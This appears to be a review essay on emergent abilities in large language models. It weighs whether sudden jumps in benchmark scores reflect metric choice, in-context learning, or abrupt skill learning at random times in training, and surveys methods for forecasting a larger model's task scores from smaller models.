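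Miranda describes this as the reverse of the GPT-3 experiment, because the group started with a lenient score and replaced it with a harsh one. The experiment shows that scoring alone can produce a convincing jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. The group was also free to look for cutoffs that gave the desired shape. Still, anyone who presents a jump as evidence of a sudden change inside a model now has to rule out this simpler explanation.

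### Exact answers, and curves that still bend

The BIG-bench organisers had already noticed that jumps depend on the metric, and Wei and colleagues had warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. Wei and colleagues thought this explained only part of the evidence, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks and the scoring method did not explain why the intermediate steps of a solution would suddenly improve.

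In his later blog post, Wei replies that for many tasks the exact answer is what matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. He thinks giving 37 partial credit because it may be closer than −2.591 is arbitrary and reveals little about whether the model can add. He also worries about incentives, since researchers work to improve whatever scores well on their benchmarks. Miranda disagrees about the arithmetic and argues that a student who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, and nobody concludes that the student can't do mathematics.

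Pass/fail and partial scores suit different purposes. A bill with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one misplaced bracket may not run, so someone deciding whether to use a model needs the pass/fail score. A jump in that score is a real change in what the model is good for. Someone who wants to know what the model has learnt, or what the next one will do, needs the partial score. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes a similar point from philosophy, arguing that the larger model has still acquired the ability even if the curve is gentler.

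Wei also replies that some curves bend under continuous metrics. In 2022 his group rescored three tasks with several metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. But some of those metrics can produce jumps themselves. BLEU, a standard score for translations, counts the sequences of up to four words that an answer shares with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a three-word answer identical to its reference can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, both dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, so a jump under either one doesn't refute their argument.

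When Wei plots the loss for a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, it has a large kink at the model size where the score starts to rise sharply. The Stanford argument begins with a loss that falls smoothly and shows how a metric can distort it. If the loss on a task also has a kink, the metric can't be the whole explanation. Other groups have since reported sharp changes under continuous scores in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025).

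Wei also mentions tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. The formula can't produce that pattern when loss falls steadily, because $p$ then rises steadily and $p^L$ rises with it. Wei more easily answers the objection that jumps come from the logarithmic horizontal axis. When he redrew GPT-3's arithmetic results on a linear axis, the spike remained.

### When every step has to succeed

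The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the Stanford result but draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply at some point. Many real tasks are similar. A model working through a long chain of reasoning has to get each step right, because one mistake can throw off everything after it. For such tasks, $p^L$ reflects the difficulty of the task itself, which a more forgiving score would not reduce.

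*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the same formula around to ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, setting $p^H = s$ gives the length $H$ at which it succeeds a fraction $s$ of the time:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 90% of steps right can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time. At 99% it can manage 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 690. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point and would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

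The assumption of independence is doing a lot of work in all this. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that it is false for tokens, and a large test on software agents shows how far off it can be for longer tasks. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked jobs that involved calling web services. The models passed 93% of the jobs when they did them one at a time. Multiplying the pass rates for the individual jobs predicted that 41.4% of the 20-job chains would succeed, and 74.4% did. (These figures leave out two groups of chains that contained most of the cases no model could pass.)

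Part of the gap arises because the grading didn't recheck every intermediate job. But Wan and colleagues also think that a model that succeeds at the early jobs in a chain tends to succeed at the later ones. If the same is true of digits, pass/fail scoring has less power to create jumps. In the extreme case, a model either can carry or can't, and gets all the digits right or all of them wrong. Its exact-match score is then $p$, however long the answer is. How much of a jump the metric can explain therefore depends on how errors cluster in that task.

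The choice of score still affects how sharply the performance of recent models appears to change. In *StepBench* (2026), models put the steps of a practical procedure in order. As the procedures grew from two steps to nine or more, the share that GPT-5.6-sol ordered exactly right fell from 86.8% to 33.1%, while its score based on edit distance fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. The exact-match score may also be too strict, since some steps can be swapped without harm.

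### A smooth curve found afterwards

In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer concluded from the work that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The paper itself is much more cautious, saying that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

The experiments don't support the bolder claim that a large model's abilities can be forecast from smaller models. The group's confirmed predictions were about how a change of metric would affect the scores of models that already existed. Nobody used GPT-3's three smaller versions to forecast how well the largest would multiply before looking at its results. That would require knowing how errors cluster and that the loss on multiplication, rather than on text in general, will keep following its trend.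 Small mistakes in estimating the per-token accuracy $p$ also lead to large mistakes in forecasting accuracy on whole answers. Someone who expects $p = 0.95$ when the truth is 0.90 will predict 77% on five-token answers and see 59%. On twenty-token answers, they will predict 36% and see 12%.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objects in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Wei says that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's pass/fail score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes later attempts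 to make such predictions.

Barak points out that before anyone has solved a complex task, we may not know which simpler parts it consists of, and so may not know what to measure. A developer who can forecast a model's loss precisely may still be unable to predict which tasks the model will solve that one with a tenth of the computation can't.

The objection helps safety testing only with dangers people have already thought of. A developer worried about a specific harmful skill can test small models for it using long tests and partial credit, rather than treating a score of zero as reassurance.

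### Are the abilities just in-context learning?

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and others raised a separate objection about where the abilities come from, which would matter even if every jump were real. Most of the evidence for emergent abilities comes from prompts that include solved examples, a method called in-context or few-shot learning. A test may therefore be measuring how well the model uses examples rather than whether it can do the task without them.

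Lu and others removed the examples from the prompts to separate emergent abilities from in-context learning. According to Berti and colleagues, models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families then scored close to chance on nearly every task. The two exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which mostly requires memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests a feel for the form of language. Lu and others concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language.

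Models trained to follow instructions are a difficulty for this argument because they can do many tasks without examples. Lu and others suggest that the training teaches these models to use in-context learning implicitly, with the instruction replacing the examples. According to Havlík, they claim only that this is more likely than the emergence of separate abilities. This result is weaker than the one for examples because an experimenter can't remove the instruction from a prompt and still ask the question, as they can with examples.

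If the study is right, a model is less likely to have a hidden skill that appears without any prompting. But the finding does not remove emergence, because it attributes many surprising abilities to one very general ability, few-shot learning, which itself grew with scale. A failure without examples is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill or may have failed to identify the task.

Havlík's own objection is more radical. Inside the network, examples, instructions and questions are all just patterns of input, so he thinks it makes no sense to attribute an ability to one kind of input rather than to the whole model. This goes too far, because an experimenter can remove the examples and learn something about the model from the drop in scores, whether or not its neurons process examples differently from other input.

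The age of the models Lu and others tested is a more serious limitation. Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings apply to newer models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A high score doesn't show where the ability came from, but o3 and similar models were trained to reason in ways that the older models weren't. Testing whether Lu and others' conclusion still holds would require repeating their comparison on current models, with and without examples, at several sizes of the same design.

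## The case that abilities are learned abruptly but at random times

Some jumps remain when researchers replace a pass/fail metric with a continuous one. Researchers who study these cases accept that pass/fail scoring can create a jump, but they think networks often learn a skill abruptly, within a short stretch of training. They also think luck affects the timing. Two models that differ only in their random starting point can learn the same skill at very different times, or one may never learn it. Larger models tend to learn the skill earlier and more reliably.

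### Models with equal loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss on the training text, because parameter count is a poor measure of how much a model has learnt. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on smaller amounts of the same text.

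On 12 tests, checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, whichever model they came from. Scores on eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, rose from the start. The other four tests were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of them. On these, all three large models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The 28 smaller runs never got clearly above guessing on these tests.

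Du and colleagues accordingly define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If $\eta$ is the threshold, the score above chance is zero while the loss $L$ is above $\eta$, and below $\eta$ it rises as $L$ falls. With the amount of training data fixed, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ as $L = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, so the ability appears at a model size of

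$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A slightly lower threshold can therefore require a much larger model. If $\alpha$ is 0.35, close to the corrected Chinchilla value, halving the gap between $\eta$ and the floor $L_\infty$ raises the required model size about sevenfold.

To answer the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability given to the correct option stayed flat, then started rising at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score improved before that point but was still no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options 25% on every question. Du and colleagues also compared the LaMDA Brier scores reported by Schaeffer's group with uniform guessing. If Schaeffer's group divided each score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues assume, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform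 guessing.

Scores rise gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so these results show a bend in the curve more than a jump. Du and colleagues did not rescore the word problems with a continuous metric. Learning to answer multiple-choice questions probably does not explain the threshold on MMLU, because scores on a reading test in a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU is simply harder. The value 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and mixture of text. They trained each configuration once, so they could not see whether the threshold moves between repeated runs.

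### The same network, trained hundreds of times

In a training run, a number called the seed fixes the random choices, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the data. Scaling charts usually show one run at each model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (ICML 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same networks repeatedly with different seeds.

| Task | Runs per setting | Lower group of runs | Upper group of runs |
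|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 200 | Fail on the longer sums | Can do the longer sums |
| Counting sequences of length 60 after training on up to 30 | 250 | Fail on the longer sequences | Can do the longer sequences |
| MMLU, after resetting part of a finished model | 80 | Near 0% | 25% or more |
| Turning statements into questions | 80 | Near 0% | Near 100% |

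In each task, at some model sizes or mixtures of training data, the scores had a bimodal distribution, with two groups and few runs in between.

A network can fail the question task completely and still have learnt something. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and the test used sentences on which they differ. Most three-layer networks scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learnt the wrong rule perfectly. The larger networks were more consistent, but which rule they learnt still depended on chance.

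The MMLU experiment comes closest to training a real language model. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all of them scored at least about 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reliably reached that score with 10%.

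Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a score near zero means the model didn't give valid answers. The two groups differ mainly in whether they had relearnt the answer format, and the experiment offers little evidence about how models learn law or history.

Exact-match scoring could have produced the two groups in the addition task, so the researchers also used a continuous score. For each sum, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all the sums. The runs still fell into two groups. Across runs, the distribution of the loss on the MMLU answers also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, $p < 0.001$), while the distribution of the loss on the training text had only one. Repeated runs can therefore have almost the same overall loss even when some have a skill and others don't.

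### How a rising chance looks like a jump

Suppose successful runs score 95, failed runs score 5, and larger models succeed more often. If a share $q$ of runs succeeds, the average score is $95q + 5(1-q) = 5 + 90q$.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Score of any single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.1 | 14 | 5 or 95 |
| Second | 0.3 | 32 | 5 or 95 |
| Third | 0.5 | 50 | 5 or 95 |
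| Fourth | 0.7 | 68 | 5 or 95 |
| Largest | 0.9 | 86 | 5 or 95 |

The average score climbs by 18 points at every step, but a developer who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 5 or 95. If the runs are independent, 57% of such developers would see a single clean jump, though not all at the same size. Another 41% would see a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and 2% would see no change. The same caution applies to speech models, since developers have reported jumps in them from single runs.

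The addition networks behaved much like this. As they grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

A changing success rate can make larger models look worse. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks, the average score first fell and then rose, although the successful runs kept improving. This may also explain why scores fall before they rise on the language tasks Wei mentions, but testing that would require training those models repeatedly.

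Network size mattered as well as luck. Every one-layer counting network, however wide, failed on the longer sequences, although all were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers or a width of two attention heads. This supports Wei and colleagues' suggestion that some tasks need a minimum number of layers. But most runs failed at that minimum, so a chart based on one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

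### Induction heads

The best-known case of an abrupt change inside a language model involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one to that token and the ones before it. This set of weights is called an attention pattern, and the head copies information from each of those tokens in proportion to its weight.

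An induction head helps a model to repeat sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again.

1. In an earlier layer, one head gives each token information about the token just before it, so "Lovelace" now carries the information that it followed "Ada".
2. In a later layer, the induction head matches the new "Ada" with that information and puts its weight on "Lovelace".
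3. The head copies "Lovelace" forward, which makes it the more probable next token.

This requires no knowledge of Ada Lovelace and works for meaningless strings too. It is a simple form of in-context learning, or learning from the prompt. If Lu and others are right that in-context learning explains many supposedly emergent abilities, then how this mechanism forms matters for all of those abilities.

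*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2022 study in which Olsson and others saw induction heads form after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models' gain from context, measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, increased sharply, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson's group built the first step of the mechanism into the network's design. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

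*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect a jump. It analysed mathematically how a one-layer network learns the copying step. With softmax attention, the standard kind, it found a first-order phase transition as the amount of training data increases. In such a transition, as when water freezes, one state changes to another without intermediate stages. Ordinary training runs confirmed this result. With a simplified, linear form of attention, the pattern instead began to form at a critical point and then developed smoothly, so the abruptness depends on details of the architecture.

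But a sudden improvement in behaviour can come from gradual changes inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) likewise found that networks gradually built useful internal features before they suddenly mastered a task.

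Different internal changes can also happen at different times and speeds. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked two of them in models with about a billion parameters: the formation of induction heads and the tendency of attention heads to put much of their weight on the first token. One change took 10 to 20 times as many training tokens to appear as the other, and only one was sharp, while the other was gradual.

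### Moving attention patterns back in time

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured how much luck matters in ordinary language models. They used Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, and trained nine new copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Counting the original, this made ten seeds per size.

Their results show that two runs can have nearly the same score and still differ on many individual questions. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models' answers to two science tests settled at about 0.5. This disagreement weakens what otherwise seems to be evidence against random timing. Benchmark scores were similar across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out, both with spikes in their training loss. The models also started giving non-random answers at about the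 same stage, after roughly 2 billion tokens.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each, but looked at one prompt at a time. In the main example, the prompt contains a string ending in 9, then repeats the string without the 9. The researchers counted the ability as present when 9 became the model's most probable next token, and searched the 154 checkpoints of each run for the first that met this test.

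At the smaller sizes, some runs never learnt to complete the string. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learnt it, but at different times. Larger models learnt it earlier on average. In an individual run, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

The researchers then tested whether attention patterns caused the jump, by transplanting them into an earlier version of the model:

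1. They took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one saved just before it.
2. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
3. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but forced one head to use its later pattern, leaving all the parameters as they were. They noted how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They repeated this for every head, chose the 16 with the largest effect, and transplanted those patterns together. (They left out heads that were only shifting weight to the first token.)

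The transplant recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. For the repeated string, two of the chosen heads had the expected attention patterns, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. The method also worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and choosing which of two people in a sentence to name next. In the last case, a head that had put much of its weight on "John" moved most of it to "Mary", the correct answer.

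So the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information but didn't attend to it. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the attention patterns and the ability appeared. Still, the transplanted patterns came from the same prompt, so they contained the location of the answer. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on that prompt.

The changes may also be less abrupt than they look. Checkpoints are mostly 1,000 training steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so a change that looks instantaneous could have taken up to 0.7% of the run. Miranda's point about single tokens also applies, since their probability can rise steeply while the loss falls steadily.

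More importantly, even within a single run, the same model learnt different prompts of the same task at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the heads that mattered for different copying prompts overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance, but in one of the seven runs the overlap was only 1.4 times that expected by chance. A test of copying with hundreds of prompts would therefore show a more gradual rise.

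### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues built a puzzle with one known correct attention pattern, because nobody knows such a pattern for ordinary text. The network reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, a rule the researchers call a sparse linear map. For example, if an output depends on bits 2, 7 and 11, and those are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0. Each output depends on the same three positions throughout training, and the network has to learn which ones.

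A network that has found bits 2 and 7 but not bit 11 still does no better than chance, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. Training works by reinforcing small improvements, and in this puzzle there are almost none until the network has found all three bits.

The loss of a one-layer network stayed level for long periods and then dropped, each time because the network had learnt one output bit. In the case the researchers examined closely, two attention heads settled on the right inputs at the same moment. Networks trained from different random seeds learnt the output bits in different orders and at different times. Since the drops occur in the loss itself, pass/fail scoring can't have caused them.

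When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, the network learnt the puzzle smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight inputs per output, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but finished learning in under 1,000 steps with it.

The difficulty depends on the number of relevant bits and the length of the input. With 8 input bits, the networks could learn any version. With 16, the hardest versions were those in which each output depended on about half the inputs. This makes sense, because there are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all 16. With 32 bits, the networks nearly always failed unless the output depended on one bit or on all of them. Length itself also makes the search harder, since the networks nearly always failed even when the output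 depended on two bits out of 32, which can be chosen in only 496 ways.

Length had the same effect in a second puzzle, where each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Although this pattern is simple, the networks took longer to start learning it as the rows grew. With rows of 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 steps.

More attention heads helped in both puzzles, even when each head was small. The researchers suggest that each head gives the network another chance to find the right pattern, which would explain why larger models learn such skills earlier. But adding layers made the networks worse at the linear map, and those with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it. The MLP-Mixer, a different kind of network, learnt the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on the puzzle with rows of cells.

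### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

If models learn skills in jumps, their overall loss can still fall smoothly, as long as there are many skills and most of them are rarely needed. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, and that a model has either learnt a unit or not. The most frequently useful units come first, and the $k$-th one helps with a share of tokens

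$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that learning a unit lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$. The average loss of a model that has learnt the first $n$ units is then approximately

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, and the loss follows a power law in size like the one Kaplan's group found.

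In the Pythia models, the measured value of $\alpha$ was about 0.083. With that value, the thousandth unit helps with about one token in 22,000. If learning that unit lowered the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, the average loss would fall by only 0.0002 nats. That is too little to notice in the overall loss, even though a test of that one skill would show a dramatic change.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task that combined 500 parity puzzles, some much more common than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, but the average loss followed a power law.

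In real text, however, only some tokens showed a single sharp drop in loss. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues propose that most tokens depend on many units at once. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain a sharp drop by one unit and a smooth decline by many.

They also searched for the units by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how the smallest Pythia model would adjust its parameters to predict each one better. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The researchers estimated an uncertainty of 0.2 or more in the measured slope, so the result supports the theory only weakly.

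They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run at each model size, so some of the sharp drops could have been noise. Later work by Baherwani and colleagues eases the concern about noise, because the ability to continue a numbered list also appeared abruptly across repeated runs.

However, the theory doesn't fully explain the timing. It predicts that models learn skills in order of frequency, but in the repeated runs they learned the same skill at different times. In the linear map, every output bit is equally frequent, so frequency can't determine the order. Perhaps in real text frequency determines roughly when a model learns a skill, and the exact time depends on chance.

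*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory to explain why a larger model gains less when new text is scarce, since repeated text doesn't supply examples of new rare skills.

### From small models to large ones

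The evidence for random timing comes mainly from very small models. The largest model in the transplant experiment has 410 million parameters, and the tasks require only a one-token answer that is usually already in the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

For any given skill, luck seems to matter less as models grow. All ten seeds learnt to copy the string at 160 million parameters, and the larger Qwen model relearnt the exam format reliably. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) includes three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model whose average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, although their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. Bad luck is very unlikely to stop a large model from learning a common skill, but it might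 still stop the model from learning a rare one that it is barely capable of learning.

Reasoning probably combines many skills, which could make its improvement more or less abrupt. A model could fail a problem that requires ten skills until it learnt the last missing one, just as it fails a ten-token exact-match question until it gets every token right. On a benchmark that mixes many types of problem, the average score could still rise smoothly.

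Du's group provides the only direct evidence here on reasoning in fairly large models. Three models with up to 32 billion parameters all began to improve on the GSM8K word problems at about the same loss. If luck had a large effect on the overall score, they would probably have begun at different points. This is consistent with models learning single skills at random times but improving on broad benchmarks at predictable times. The evidence is weak, though, because there was only one run per model and these problems were scored only as pass or fail.

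Developers now also train models to reason after the models have learnt to predict text, and none of these experiments covers that stage. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to train a capable model many times and track its progress on individual reasoning problems with a continuous score. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues surveyed the available sets of repeated training runs. The largest models were ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and their checkpoints were not public.

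## Whether new abilities can be forecast before a model is trained

The three views have different implications for forecasting. If Wei is right, flat scores from small models don't help predict what a larger one will do. If the Stanford group is right, a continuous score on the same small models should help somewhat. If chance decides when a model learns a skill, forecasters can hope to predict the average of many runs but not the result of a single one. Since 2024, several groups have tried to make such forecasts.

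### From computation to loss, and from loss to score

The usual method has two stages. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, write them as

$$\ell \approx \alpha C^{-\beta} + \gamma, \qquad \text{score} \approx a\,\sigma\big(b(\ell-\ell_0)\big) + c$$

The first formula is a scaling law that gives the loss $\ell$ from the training computation $C$. The second converts the loss into a test score using the S-shaped function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant $c$ is the score from guessing, $\ell_0$ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and $b$ sets the steepness and is negative because scores rise as loss falls. The forecaster fits both curves to existing models, extends the first to the planned model's computation and puts the resulting loss into the second. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*,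 chose an S-curve because scores start at chance for weak models with a high loss and level off near 100% for strong models with a low loss. Researchers have fitted similar curves to speech models.

Suppose a score rises from 0 to 100%, passes 50% at a loss of 2.00, and has $b = -20$. A forecaster who predicts a loss 0.05 too low gets these results:

| True loss | True score | Forecast score | Error in points |
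|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 2.10 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 2.00 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 1.90 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 1.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.2 |

An error of about 2.5% in the loss hardly affects the forecast at the ends of the curve but ruins it in the middle, where the ability appears.

Developers can predict the loss much more accurately than that. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the model card for a family of open language models, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. The forecast used 300 times less computation than the training run and was within 0.2% of the actual loss. On a loss of 2, that is an error of 0.004, which would shift the score in the table by at most two points.

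The second stage is harder. If every small model scores at chance, their scores fit any curve that is flat over their range and rises later. Delphi models trained with less than about $10^{21}$ FLOPs scored at chance on several benchmarks, so Marin fitted the second curve to other developers' models. This works only for tasks that some existing model can already do. Marin forecast scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test this way, but its model card reports the forecast error only for the loss.

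Such forecasts have a mixed record. Bhagia's group predicted scores on MMLU and three other benchmarks to within 3% relative error, but its errors were larger on three sets of science questions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. One likely reason is that developers often change their training data from one model to the next. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds to ability across model sizes and designs as long as the data stays the same.

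Some researchers have dropped the two stages. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) fitted accuracy directly to the training budget, with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, and found that this extrapolated better than the two-stage method. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network trained on the records of public models instead of formulas. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves. But it extrapolates from a model's earlier accuracy scores, so it can't make a forecast until some of those scores exist.

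### Probability on the wrong answers

Schaeffer and two of his co-authors on the "mirage" paper returned to the problem a year later. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual multiple-choice questions through the steps that turn a model's output into a mark:

1. The model gives the right answer a log-probability, measured against everything it could have written.
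2. The program converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. It divides that by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. It marks the answer correct if no other option has a larger share.

The group tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability in step 1 had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% after step 3 and was lower still after step 4.

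Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong ones 1%, with the other 95% going to text that isn't an option. The scoring program marks it correct. A larger model gives the right answer 20%, but one wrong option 30% and the other two 1% each. The right answer is now ten times as probable, but its share of the probability given to the four options has fallen from 40% to 38%, and the program marks the model wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with computation, probably because larger models learn what kind of answer a question calls for.

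These shifts don't simply cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them can overtake the right answer. The group suggests that others try forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

This result also weakens the group's earlier case. In 2023 they made LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, but in 2024 they found that the same switch did almost nothing to restore the link between scores and computation. A continuous score can therefore still be hard to predict. However, the explanation fits single questions better than whole benchmarks, since MMLU is also multiple choice and Bhagia's group forecast its average well. It doesn't apply to word problems, which have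 no options to choose from.

### Making the task easier for small models

When small models all fail at a task, a forecaster can give them help, measure how much they need, and work out when a model will need none. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by training models further on the task, using OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with saved checkpoints.

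1. They took checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance.
2. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, sometimes only a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount $D$, they estimated the loss $E$ at which scores began to rise. With more examples, weaker checkpoints succeeded.
4. They extended this trend down to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, and compared the answer with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

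The fitted formula is $\text{score} = A\max(E(D)-\ell,\,0)+B$, with $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$. Here $\ell$ is the loss from the original training, and $A$, $B$, $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants. The table shows how much more computation went into the first successful model than into the best model the forecast required.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast held |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the computation |
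| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

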